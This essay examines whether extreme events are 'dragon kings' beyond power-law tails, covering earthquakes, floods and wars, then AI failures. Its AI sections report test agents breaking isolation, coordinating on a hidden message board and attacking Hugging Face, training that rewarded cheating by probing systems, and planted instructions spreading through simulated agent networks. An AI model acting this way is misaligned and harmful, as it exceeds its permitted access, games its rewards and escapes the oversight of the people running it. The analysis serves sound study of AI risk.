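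Main and Naylor say gaps like this may be illusory, because the largest event in a power-law sample is often far bigger than the rest. They also warn that searching for dragon kings can itself create a bias. Sachs and colleagues drew their zone around the aftershocks of the earthquake they were testing, which guaranteed that it would contain a large earthquake and many much smaller ones. Under Båth's law, an earthquake's largest aftershock is typically about 1.2 magnitudes smaller than the earthquake itself, which means it releases about 1/63 of the energy. Helmstetter and Sornette showed in 2003 that the Gutenberg–Richter law can produce this gap when larger earthquakes trigger more aftershocks, as they do in reality.

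Kagan and colleagues used a zone that other seismologists had published in 1998, before the earthquake. All the earthquakes in that zone from 1967 to 2005, including the late one, fit the Gutenberg–Richter law within its 95% limits.

Other Californian evidence is mixed. Amitrano found that earthquakes above magnitude 6 departed from the power law between 1990 and 2010, but Field and Page could explain the data for the southern San Andreas fault without characteristic earthquakes. Main and Naylor found the evidence for characteristic earthquakes far from compelling but did not rule them out.

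### A second attempt

In their 2024 review, Li and colleagues accept that the characteristic model failed its tests but argue that some great earthquakes may still be dragon kings. They do not require a dragon-king earthquake to recur at the same size or stay within one segment, so Tohoku no longer counts against the idea. This definition is more realistic, but it drops the features that let Kagan and Jackson test the old model.

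The review describes several mechanisms besides runaway ruptures. For example, strongly coupled faults might slip together, or one rupturing segment might set off others. As in the sandpile, such a cascade can spread through the whole system if each broken segment triggers at least one more on average.

The statistical evidence in the review is thin. Li and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Pisarenko and Sornette, which found that earthquakes above about magnitude 8.1 in 14 subduction zones (where one plate slides under another) follow a different distribution from smaller ones. But they also cite it as an example of large earthquakes falling below the Gutenberg–Richter law, a pattern that they say does not produce dragon kings. Their own example is the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake in China. They compared it with other earthquakes within five distances, from 100 to 2,000 km, and over periods of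 10, 20 and 30 years. Judged by eye on their plots, it was an outlier in every combination except 2,000 km and 30 years. They acknowledged that nobody had yet run a targeted test.

Li and Sornette then ran a statistical test on two earthquakes in northern China. They found low p-values for the 1975 Haicheng earthquake and p-values between 0.02 and 0.05 for the 1976 Tangshan earthquake, which killed nearly 240,000 people according to official figures. In both cases, they warned about the small number of earlier earthquakes.

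Other reasons for doubt are stronger. The Haicheng comparison with earlier earthquakes starts no earlier than November 1970, so barely four years of activity define what was ordinary for that area. The later earthquakes used for comparison are largely aftershocks, and Båth's law leads us to expect a big gap in magnitude between a mainshock and its largest aftershock. Li and Sornette drew the area boundaries from a map of earthquake density that gives larger earthquakes more weight, so the two suspected dragon kings and their aftershocks helped to determine which earthquakes they were compared with.

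They also looked briefly at four other earthquakes, including Tohoku and a magnitude 4.2 one at a geothermal site in Iceland. Most of the p-values were 0.02 or lower. But they skipped the search for natural clusters, and for Tohoku and Wenchuan they used the aftershock zone, as Sachs and colleagues had at Parkfield. They present these results only as a reason for further tests.

Chinese seismologists forecast the Haicheng earthquake, and the authorities evacuated people in freezing weather. A swarm of small earthquakes had preceded it, along with changes in groundwater and in the tilt of the land. Li and Sornette see these signs and the low p-values as supporting each other. But the dragon-king test could not have contributed to the forecast, because it requires the magnitude of the main earthquake. Tangshan, which passed the same test, struck 17 months later without an official warning.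 *How to quantify earthquake predictability?*, a 2026 review, still describes better forecasting as something that would follow if the hypothesis were validated.

### Landslides, fires and eruptions

Sachs and colleagues also examined landslides and wildfires and found that the largest followed the same power laws as the smaller ones. The wildfire result is surprising because simulated forest fires do have dragon kings. In the standard models, fires that sweep the whole system are much more frequent than the smaller ones would suggest. A mechanism that works in a simulation may therefore have little effect in a real forest, where the weather, roads and firefighters also influence how far a fire spreads. (The power law is only approximate for real fires. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* notes that the sizes of fires on American federal land do not follow one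 over their whole range.)

Volcanic eruptions are a good test because the largest were enormous. Tambora in Indonesia ejected about 150 cubic kilometres of material in 1815, and Toba ejected about 2,800 some 73,000 years ago. Sornette and Ouillon report that both fall on the line extrapolated from smaller eruptions. If anything, the line bends downwards at the far end, as expected on a finite planet. Main and Naylor add that some individual volcanoes have characteristic eruptions, preceded by measurable deformation of the ground. The worldwide record can therefore fit the ordinary tail even if some volcanoes don't.

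### Rain and hurricanes

Rainfall also follows a power law up to a point and then falls below it, because the atmosphere can hold only so much water. Peters, Christensen and Neelin, whose work Sornette and Ouillon summarize, asked whether hurricanes were an exception. A hurricane draws heat from the warm sea surface, and its winds increase that transfer, so it can last for days or weeks, longer than ordinary clusters of clouds.

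The team used independent criteria to identify the hurricanes in a worldwide database, then compared them with other rain events. The frequency of hurricanes fell much more slowly with size, so hurricanes extended the tail and made the largest events far more likely. Whether they count as dragon kings depends on the baseline. They exceed the tapering tail of ordinary rain but not the original power law, so extrapolating that power law would not have underestimated them.

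Even so, this is some of the best evidence for a second population, because the researchers did not identify hurricanes by how much rain fell. The Venezuelan storm of December 1999 is a weaker example. It brought 410 mm of rain in one day to an airport where the previous record since 1961 was 140 mm. Süveges and Davison sorted the airport's rainfall into three types and placed the storm in a heavy-tailed type consisting of long wet spells. Sornette and Ouillon call it a "genuine dragon-king", but Süveges and Davison included the storm in the data they used to define the types.

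### A flood record made of unequal pieces

River floods show how an analyst can create an outlier by accident. Sachs and colleagues plotted the largest flood of each year on the Colorado River in Arizona from 1921 to 1962, then added two older floods, one from 1884 at 8,800 cubic metres per second and one from 1,200–1,600 years ago at an estimated 14,000. They concluded that one power law could account for the three largest floods, so there were no dragon kings. Sornette and Ouillon thought the plot looked more like two populations, but explained why it supports neither conclusion.

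The largest flood in a record tends to grow with the length of the record. For a power law, the maximum over $n$ years is roughly proportional to $n^{1/\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ were 2, the largest flood in 1,400 years would be nearly six times the largest in 42 years, because

$$\left(\frac{1400}{42}\right)^{1/2} \approx 5.8.$$

The larger flood looks extreme when added to the 42-year record because the hundreds of smaller floods from the same 1,400 years are missing. Sornette and Ouillon therefore regard the two older floods as a statistical artifact. They leave open whether the largest flood between 1921 and 1962 was a dragon king.

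Wheatley and Sornette's comparison of older pandemics with outbreaks since 1960 has a similar flaw.

### Terrorist attacks and wars

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next deadliest terrorist attack. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) asked whether that made them an outlier. In their database of 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, those with at least ten deaths fit a power law with α of about 1.4. At that exponent, the gap formula gives an 8% chance that the largest event is at least six times the second largest.

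Their own estimate did not depend on the runner-up. They removed the 2001 attacks and repeated the following steps many times:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the remaining attacks, allowing the same attack to appear more than once.
2. Choose the threshold and fit the tail to this sample.
3. Calculate the chance that at least one attack in the fitted tail would be as deadly as those of 2001.

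The estimate is the average of these chances, and repeating the fit shows how much it depends on which attacks happen to be in the record. Clauset and Woodard also tried a lognormal and a stretched exponential tail, because the data were not enough to distinguish these from a power law. Overall, they put the chance of at least one such attack during the period at 11–35%. The result held when they accounted for weapon type and the target country's economic development, and when they used only data up to 1998.

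Removing the largest event before fitting makes the tail slightly too thin, so these estimates are probably a little low. The method also assumes that the death tolls are independent draws from one worldwide process. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) objects that attacks come in clusters and that history is a poor guide to rare human acts. Someone who relied on past data in 1864 would have expected no American president to be killed in office over the next 40 years, but three were. These objections are a good reason to distrust a forecast for the next decade, but they are less of a problem for the claim that the 2001 death toll did not lie far beyond the existing tail.

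Wars have an even heavier tail. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) reports a fit to the largest of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. For wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, α is about 0.53. With that exponent, one in 47 of these wars would kill at least ten million people in battle, so one or two on that scale would not be surprising. The deadliest war would also have about a 30% chance of being at least ten times as deadly as the next.

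*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) finds that the whole record is consistent with a model in which neither the rate of wars nor the distribution of their sizes changes over time. This is odd, given how much weapons, trade and the number of states have changed. The paper suggests that opposing trends may have cancelled out, hiding a real change. Because the tail is so heavy and there are so few wars, a small group of dragon kings could also go undetected, so the good fit is only weak evidence against them.

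### What pooling can hide

Li and Sornette think good fits to worldwide data are misleading. They say pooling earthquakes from many faults is like studying human height without recording sex or age. One fault's dragon king might go unnoticed among thousands of ordinary earthquakes from elsewhere. Sornette and Ouillon make the same point about snow avalanches. A single path has too few avalanches for a statistical test, so researchers pool those from a whole mountain range. Yet an avalanche on one path may become exceptional because earlier snow has filled the gullies, or because the avalanche flattens the forest that would have slowed it.

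Combining data from many faults can hide a dragon king. Suppose that a fault has 20 earthquakes above some energy $u$, that α = 1, and that a special mechanism produces one of energy $2{,}000u$. The power law for that fault predicts an average of $20/2{,}000 = 0.01$ earthquakes that large, so this one stands out. If the data are combined with those from 99 similar faults that have no dragon king, there are 2,000 earthquakes above $u$, and the power law predicts an average of one of at least $2{,}000u$, so the dragon king falls exactly on the power-law line.

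The same numbers could also come from 100 faults with no dragon kings. Each fault has about a 1% chance of an earthquake that large, so there is a 63% chance of at least one among the 100. A researcher who studied only the fault where it happened would get a p-value of 0.01, but after correcting for the other 99 faults, the result would be as unremarkable as it is in the combined data. The sizes alone can't show whether pooling the faults has hidden a real dragon king or separating them has created a false one.

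This makes the hypothesis hard to refute. If the worldwide data follow a power law, its supporters can say the dragon kings are on individual faults. If a particular fault shows nothing unusual, they can say it was the wrong fault, the boundaries were wrong, or the test was too weak. Li and colleagues also suggest that dragon kings might appear in the energy earthquakes radiate instead of in the usual measure of their size. Each of these replies is reasonable on its own, but someone who can use all of them will never have to give up the hypothesis. The reply that the test was too weak is especially fair, since with 20 earthquakes and $b = 1$ the DK test needs a gap of about 1.4 magnitudes between the two largest to reach significance at the 5% level.

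In 2009, Sornette suggested using physical models to identify the regions where dragon kings should occur, without looking at the earthquakes there. Amitrano's simulations of breaking rock suggest one possible criterion. They produced abnormally large ruptures when the rock was brittle, with high internal friction, but a clean power law when the friction coefficient was 0.5. Li and Sornette's clusters don't meet Sornette's condition, because they come from the earthquake record.

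Kagan and colleagues say that a decisive test needs about 15 to 20 relevant earthquakes within a few years, whereas a single fault may not have one for centuries. Researchers could avoid that wait by naming many faults in advance, some where physical conditions make dragon kings more likely and some where they don't, and comparing the two groups as earthquakes occur. Peters and colleagues could make a similar comparison for rain because they could recognize a hurricane without knowing how much rain it produced. Seismologists have not yet agreed on how to recognize a dragon-king fault before it breaks.

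## Could AI failures be amplified in this way?

AI failures are easier to study than earthquakes because researchers can run a thousand copies of the same system and record everything each one does. They have found that language models, the systems behind chatbots, often make the same mistakes as one another. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (language models that can take actions, such as running programs) joined an attack that no person had ordered. Both behaviors resemble mechanisms that produce dragon kings in physical models. But nobody has yet shown that these mechanisms make the largest AI failures bigger or more frequent than one would extrapolate from smaller ones.

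### Many copies of one model

Identical blocks under equal loads can all slip together. The closest equivalent in AI is a single model that thousands of businesses use. If the model has a flaw, every copy has it, and the same unusual input could make them all fail on the same day. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect many agents to depend on a few similar models because the most advanced ones are so expensive to train. They add that some new developers had recently built competitive models more cheaply.

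The analogy with the blocks is imperfect because one block's slip increases the pull on the next, while copies of a model can fail together without interacting.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how often copies fail together. They gave small, openly available models questions about common misconceptions, each with one right and one wrong answer. Copies of the same model, working separately, had an average error correlation of 0.68. (A correlation of 0 would mean that one copy's mistakes say nothing about another's, and 1 would mean that they always err on the same questions.) If $N$ agents have error correlation $\rho$, they are worth about

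$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Ten copies are therefore worth about 1.4 independent agents. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the number can never exceed $1/\rho$, or about 1.5. Between models from different developers, the correlation was 0.40.

To see how this affects the chance of a joint failure, suppose that agents are wrong 44% of the time on average, the rate Begin and colleagues used to show what independent errors would look like. Suppose also that the error rate varies across questions, following a beta distribution, a standard choice for proportions.

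| Ten agents | Error correlation | Worth how many independent agents | Chance that all ten are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 10 | 0.03% |
| Different models | 0.40 | 2.2 | 9% |
| Copies of one model | 0.68 | 1.4 | 23% |

The distribution of the number of failing agents then has a peak at its high end, like the peak produced by system-wide slips of stiffly connected blocks. Begin and colleagues saw such peaks in their data, where all ten agents were right or all ten were wrong far more often than they would be if their errors were independent.

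They also identified one cause, the common practice of training a model to favour the kind of answer that received higher ratings. In one family of models, this training raised the error correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. This evidence comes from changing the suspected cause, as did the evidence from giving rats a convulsant. But the test was made up of popular misconceptions, which may push models towards the same errors, and even the larger model was small compared with the most advanced ones.

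*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covered far more models, using two existing collections of answers to multiple-choice questions.

| | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both models were wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |

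More accurate models had more similar errors. The regression for the first collection predicts that two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time. Coming from the same company added only two percentage points. A business that buys from two suppliers may therefore get less protection than it expects. A Google model and a model from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also warns that counting suppliers or model families may overstate how independent the models are.

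Majority voting also helps less when models make similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If 15 models made independent errors and each was right only 75% of the time, their majority would be right about 98% of the time.

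### Shared flaws or hard questions?

Two students can both fail the hardest question in an exam without copying from each other. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, apply this objection to the research on correlated errors, including the work of Kim and colleagues, which Garg co-authored. When they reanalyzed the same kind of data with a null model that allows some questions to be harder than others, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some strongly positive correlations became slightly negative.

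This isn't conclusive, because the difficulty of a question has to be estimated from the models' own answers. If every model shares a flaw, the questions that expose it just look hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with 40 closely related models that predicted people's incomes. The errors seemed unrelated when they analyzed these models alone, and the correlation appeared only when they added other kinds of models. They also proved that for any pattern of joint errors, some null model is flexible enough to make the errors look independent, a weakness that tests for dragon kings share.

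The table for ten agents is valid under either explanation, because the calculation assumes that agents err independently once the difficulty of the question is fixed. An operator who only wants to know how often every agent will fail can use the measured correlation without explaining it. The explanation matters for choosing a remedy, because a second supplier helps if the flaw belongs to one developer's models but not if the question is hard for every developer's models.

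None of these studies measured damage. The closest is a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, in which each of 20 firms interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%. But that baseline is too low, because all the firms had the same job description, so even perfect recruiters would have turned down many of the same people.

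### Errors that pass between agents

Coupling requires agents to affect one another, as when one agent's output becomes another's input. Hammond and colleagues had an older model, GPT-3.5, rewrite 100 news articles eight times in different styles and answer factual questions about each version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60%.

That loss is serious, but it came from small errors adding up along a chain rather than from a cascade. Falling from 96% to 60% over eight rewrites means that each rewrite lost about 6% of the remaining correct answers. In a system-wide cascade, the errors would have multiplied, as on an overloaded sandpile.

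Simulations have produced cascades of that kind. Hammond and colleagues describe work by Gu and colleagues on simulated networks of up to a million agents, in which harmful instructions planted in one agent spread to the rest through routine exchanges. The number of steps needed to reach every agent grew only logarithmically with the size of the network. If the number of affected agents doubles at each step, 20 steps are enough to reach a million. The result depends on agents passing on what they receive, and a real network might include agents that ignore the instructions or filters that remove them.

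### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence of amplification outside a simulation comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who work for the AI safety research organizations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

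OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on difficult cybersecurity exercises and meant to keep them isolated from one another. On 8 July, one agent left a request for help where others could find it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages through this improvised message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

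Many of these agents were stuck for the same reason. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises. These made up 22% of all the exercises but 93% of those discussed on the message board. The agents were a little like identical blocks that have all reached their limits together, coupled by the message board. They would be towards the synchronized region on the diagram of coupling and heterogeneity, but this is only an analogy because nobody has measured either quantity.

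The evidence that the agents amplified one another's work is more direct. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents together reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own exercises to get information for the others. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that the investigators could trace back to it. Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined.

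Most claims about dragon kings infer an amplifying mechanism from the size of the event. Here the investigators could read the messages and see how one agent influenced another, which is much better evidence of one.

It is still unclear whether the mechanism makes this event a dragon king. The number of participants grew partly because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, so we can't tell from the growth how many others each agent recruited. The 1,200 agents on the board were also a small minority of the tens of thousands launched, whereas a system-wide slip moves every block. And agents had been leaving one another messages during training since 12 May, so the process behind the largest episode was already present in smaller ones. If the largest episode differed mainly in how many agents were stuck and in contact, it resembles the sandpile with a hidden surplus, where it is debatable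 whether the largest avalanches have a separate origin.

### What limited the damage

The incident involved a large number of agents, but its known damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets but was still checking whether customer data had been affected. OpenAI said in August that the agents had obtained limited private data. How extreme the event looks depends on what the analyst measures, as with the market falls after the London bombings.

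OpenAI was also running the agents with weaker safeguards than it uses for its public products, so the same cascade may be less likely among agents that customers use. But two different OpenAI models took part, so variety among the agents did not prevent them from cooperating.

The record of human intervention is mixed. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, removed the agents' access and rebuilt the affected machines. With the help of AI, it reconstructed the sequence of events in hours, a task that would usually take days. OpenAI was slower. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using a message board, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know about the board. They happened to erase it when they repaired the affected system, and by 8 July the agents had set up another. OpenAI's monitoring did not alert it to the later activity until 19 July.

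By then the largest surge was over. Activity against Hugging Face had dropped sharply from the morning of 12 July. Wijk and colleagues attribute the drop to a lack of useful results and to the end of many agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators they had identified. On OpenAI's side, the limited length of each run therefore did more to slow the agents than any decision by staff. Some agents continued to attack OpenAI's internal systems until 19 July.

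Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes the signals that OpenAI missed. Those signals support Sornette's hope that a process developing inside a system leaves signs before it causes a disaster. But a single incident, like the patterns found before famous crashes, doesn't show how often such signs appear without a disaster following.

### Can AI speed up its own development?

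Automated systems with no intelligence have already pushed one another to absurd extremes. Hammond and colleagues describe two simple pricing programs on Amazon in 2011 that kept reacting to each other's prices until both listed a biology textbook for about $24 million. If one program matched its rival's price and the other charged 25% more, the price would grow only exponentially, but a $50 book would still pass $24 million after 59 rounds.

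AI research raises the possibility of something faster. If AI systems help to build better AI systems, and the better ones help even more, the percentage growth rate could itself rise. In the equation for runaway growth, this requires δ to be above 0. Let $x$ stand for the ability of AI systems, and suppose that their help speeds up research in proportion to $x^{a}$, while the remaining problems become harder in proportion to $x^{b}$. Then

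$$\frac{dx}{dt} = k\,x^{1+a-b}, \qquad \delta = a - b.$$

If $a$ is larger than $b$, growth is faster than exponential. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If $b$ is larger, the percentage growth rate falls even though AI is doing more and more of the work.

The share of research that AI performs therefore says little about δ. It doesn't even give the speed of research. If AI does a share $s$ of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research speeds up by a factor of

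$$\frac{1}{1-s}.$$

The maximum speedup is 1.33 times when AI does a quarter of the work, 5 times when it does 80% and 20 times when it does 95%. People remain the bottleneck until AI can do nearly everything, although AI could also help them work faster.

Faster progress would not prove that AI is speeding up its own development, because developers may also be hiring more people and buying more computing power. A convincing test would hold staff and computing power constant and check whether each generation of AI shortens the time to the next. As of September 2026, nobody had shown a self-sustaining loop of this kind. That is only moderately reassuring, since exponential and runaway growth look almost the same at first.

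OpenAI did observe a narrower kind of feedback in a training run that contributed to the main model in the July incident. It found that attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding computer systems became more frequent during the run, and that training then rewarded these attempts, which reinforced them. OpenAI says this may have contributed to the model's behaviour in July. Like the feedback in the pricing programs, this can make bad behaviour more common, but it isn't evidence that AI is accelerating its own development. People could also interrupt the feedback, and OpenAI later locked away the model and delayed other training runs.

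### A model of sudden thresholds

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to connect sudden changes in an AI system to a heavy-tailed distribution of losses. The model has a control parameter, called $c$ here to avoid confusion with the tail exponent. It could stand for computing power or the intensity of attacks on the system, and it varies at random. While $c$ is below a critical value $c^{*}$, the system is safe and the loss is zero. Once $c$ exceeds that value, the system moves to a harmful state, and the loss is proportional to

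$$(c - c^{*})^{mp}.$$

The exponent $m$ describes how far the system moves, and $p$ describes how quickly the loss grows with that movement. In Perrier's main example, $m$ is 1/2.

For the loss to exceed $y$, $c$ must exceed the critical value by an amount proportional to $y^{1/(mp)}$. If $c$ has a power-law tail with exponent $a$, the loss therefore has one with exponent

$$\alpha = \frac{a}{mp}.$$

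With $a = 2$ and $mp = 2$, for example, α is 1, so the losses have a heavier tail than the parameter does. But if the tail of $c$ is exponential, the loss does not have a power-law tail. In this version of the model, crossing a threshold can make an existing heavy tail heavier but can't create one.

The mathematics also has a gap, because Perrier's theorem assumes that the amount by which $c$ must exceed the critical value shrinks to zero as the loss grows, but in the formula above it increases. If it did shrink, the probability of exceeding any huge loss would approach the probability that $c$ exceeds the critical value at all. Infinite losses would then have a positive probability, which is inconsistent with a power law.

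The example doesn't produce the sudden jump that Perrier assumes, either. It represents the system as a ball that settles in a dip of the curve $x^3 - cx$, where $x$ is the state of the system. When $c$ is below 0, the curve has no dip, so there is no safe state. When $c$ is above 0, the dip is at $\sqrt{c/3}$, which moves smoothly away from zero as $c$ increases.

Perrier calls this a toy model, uses no data and doesn't specify what the control parameter would be in practice. Keeping such a parameter well below its critical value is sensible advice, but no one can follow it until the parameter has been identified. The model also can't test the dragon-king hypothesis, because it assigns zero loss to everything below the threshold and so has no ordinary failures to compare with the extreme ones.

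### Jumps that depend on the measure

A sudden rise in what AI systems can do, or in how badly they can fail, doesn't always require a threshold inside the system. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

An evaluator who recorded only completed tasks could see a system go abruptly from almost useless to fairly reliable, even if its performance on single steps improved steadily. The abrupt rise in completed tasks is therefore not evidence of a phase transition.

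The jump can still matter, because some harms happen only when every step succeeds. If an AI breaks into a network, the victim is no better off because the AI's skill at each step improved smoothly. But the smooth improvement does help forecasters, who may see the danger coming well before the first task succeeds if they track the reliability of single steps.

### Disruptions that accumulate

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two ways AI could cause human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilization. One is a single abrupt event, such as an extremely powerful AI system escaping human control. The other, which Kasirzadeh argues researchers have neglected, is a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a modest shock brings it down.

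The process has four stages. A disturbance, such as a software fault or a wave of false information, begins in one place. It spreads through connected systems, and the effects then compound as each system's trouble makes the others worse. Finally, the whole network crosses a threshold and changes abruptly. In a thought experiment not meant as a forecast, Kasirzadeh imagines a 2040 in which fabricated content has made public debate nearly impossible, insecure household devices give criminals a way to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

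Each disruption caused by an AI failure could leave society less able to withstand the next. This would resemble the sandpile in which a surplus builds up unseen, because the size of the collapse would depend on the accumulated weakness rather than the final trigger. If so, past losses could be a poor guide to future ones.

The crucial assumption is that damage builds up faster than people repair it. If disruptions add 10 points of damage a year and society repairs a fifth of the existing damage each year, the total levels off at 50 points. If society repairs half of it each year, the total levels off at 20. A collapse threshold of 40 points would be crossed only in the first case. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries but assumes that fragility grows overall, and leaves locating the thresholds to other work. Nobody has measured the rate of damage or the rate of repair.

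Repair may also speed up when the damage is visible. Nuclear regulators around the world required safety improvements after Three Mile Island. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it was isolating its agents more strictly, restricting their internet access and spending more on monitoring their reasoning. These measures could prevent the same failure from recurring, but they also depend on someone noticing the damage, which OpenAI didn't do until 19 July.

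## Could AI incident records reveal or rule out a dragon king?

Several organizations keep public records of AI failures, but the main records can't yet show whether the worst failures are dragon kings. A test for dragon kings needs a measured size for each event, but their compilers work from news reports and sort harm into a few broad levels. Even a much better record would need hundreds of incidents, possibly tens of thousands, before the absence of a runaway failure was much evidence against dragon kings. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate extreme AI losses without knowing how often they happen.

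### What the trackers record

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of media reports about harm involving AI. Its editors merge reports of the same event into one numbered incident. They added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). Atherton, one of the editors, warns readers not to treat such numbers as rates of harm. At least a dozen of the new incidents concern Kosovo, because he noticed reports of manipulated media around an election there and worked backwards through the local press.

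Incidents also differ greatly in scope. Scammers in Florida reportedly used fake images of missing dogs to ask two households for money, and each case has its own entry. A network of investment scams across 15,500 web domains has only one. Sornette's warning about cutting a mammoth into mice applies here, because splitting the network's entry into one per victim would make the tail look thinner.

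The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and more automated monitor. In September 2026 it listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards. A hazard is an event that could plausibly have led to harm, so the total includes cases in which nobody was harmed.

According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events, and language models pick out the incidents and hazards. When an event enters the monitor, a model assigns it a severity based on the top three articles at that time. New articles can be added to the event for four days, and later ones are likely to form a separate event.

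This procedure suits a robotaxi crash better than a cyberattack whose extent takes weeks to establish, such as the one on Hugging Face. A slow disaster might appear in the monitor as several moderate events, each rated from early news.

Trends in the totals are also hard to interpret. TIME reported that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, but attributed part of the rise to media attention. An OECD team told the AAAI 2026 conference that reported incidents were increasing while their share of all AI-related news events stayed stable. Neither trend measures failures per use of an AI system.

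### Severity in six steps

Researchers at MIT have gone furthest in grading the AI Incident Database's reports. Their tracker uses a language model to rate each incident for ten kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and environmental. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) based the severity scale on an existing taxonomy of AI harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the June 2026 version of the tracker, which covers 1,498 incidents. Each incident has 30 ratings from 0 to 5, because the model rates direct, indirect and inferred harm separately for each kind of harm.

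The ratings rank incidents by severity but don't measure how much worse a 5 is than a 1. For direct financial harm, 10 of the 1,498 incidents are rated 5. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that all 1,498 caused a loss of at least $u$, the minimum for a rating of 1, and that each further step multiplies the loss by the same factor. If the factor is 10, a 5 begins at $10{,}000u$ and α is about 0.54, which makes the average loss infinite. If the factor is 2, a 5 begins at $16u$ and α is about 1.8, which makes the average finite.

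The scale also stops at 5, so an incident that cost a thousand times as much as any before it would get the same score as ten others.

In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents and reached an agreement score of 0.31 for severity, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Several language models agreed with the experts' eventual consensus at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, though that agreement was low.

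Giudici and colleagues calculated how unevenly the incidents spread across the five positive levels, rather than fitting a tail to the ratings. Environmental harm was the most concentrated category, with an index of 0.4612. The index would be 0.4619 if every incident had the same rating, and almost all the incidents do have the lowest positive rating for environmental harm. In an older version of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, only one incident had done more than negligible direct damage to the environment. Giudici and colleagues caution that a high index doesn't mean greater severity, but they also suggest using it to decide which harms deserve a closer look.

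Analysts writing for the AI Incident Database say that its counts are incomplete and that it lacks cost information. This is probably why, as of October 2026, no published study appears to have fitted a power law or any other tail distribution to the severity of AI incidents.

### News coverage has its own tail

There is a published power law for AI incidents, but it describes how much coverage they get. *RiskNet* (2026) groups about 265,000 news reports into 54,386 incidents, an average of 4.87 reports each. The number of reports per incident has a heavy tail with an exponent of about 2.53. (If this is the exponent of the probability density, as is usual, α is about 1.53.)

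To turn this into a tail for harm, one would need to know how coverage grows with harm. Suppose that an incident with harm $X$ gets a number of reports $R$ proportional to $X^{\beta}$. Then

$$P(X > x) \propto \left(x^{\beta}\right)^{-1.53} = x^{-1.53\beta}.$$

If coverage is proportional to harm, the exponent for harm is also 1.53. But if an incident 100 times as harmful gets only 10 times the coverage, β is 1/2 and the exponent is about 0.77, so the average harm is infinite. Nobody has measured β, and coverage depends on much besides harm. For example, a silly answer from a famous company's chatbot may get more coverage than a fraud that ruins a hundred people.

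Many small incidents never reach the news, which distorts the tail even if analysts measure the recorded ones perfectly. Suppose the true exponent is 1.2 and the chance of coverage doubles with each tenfold rise in harm. The recorded incidents then follow a power law with an exponent of $1.2 - \log_{10} 2$, or about 0.9. For incidents so large that reporters cover all of them, the exponent returns to 1.2. An analyst could easily mistake this bend in the curve for a change in how AI systems fail, when it comes from how journalists choose stories.

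### From mild errors to severe ones

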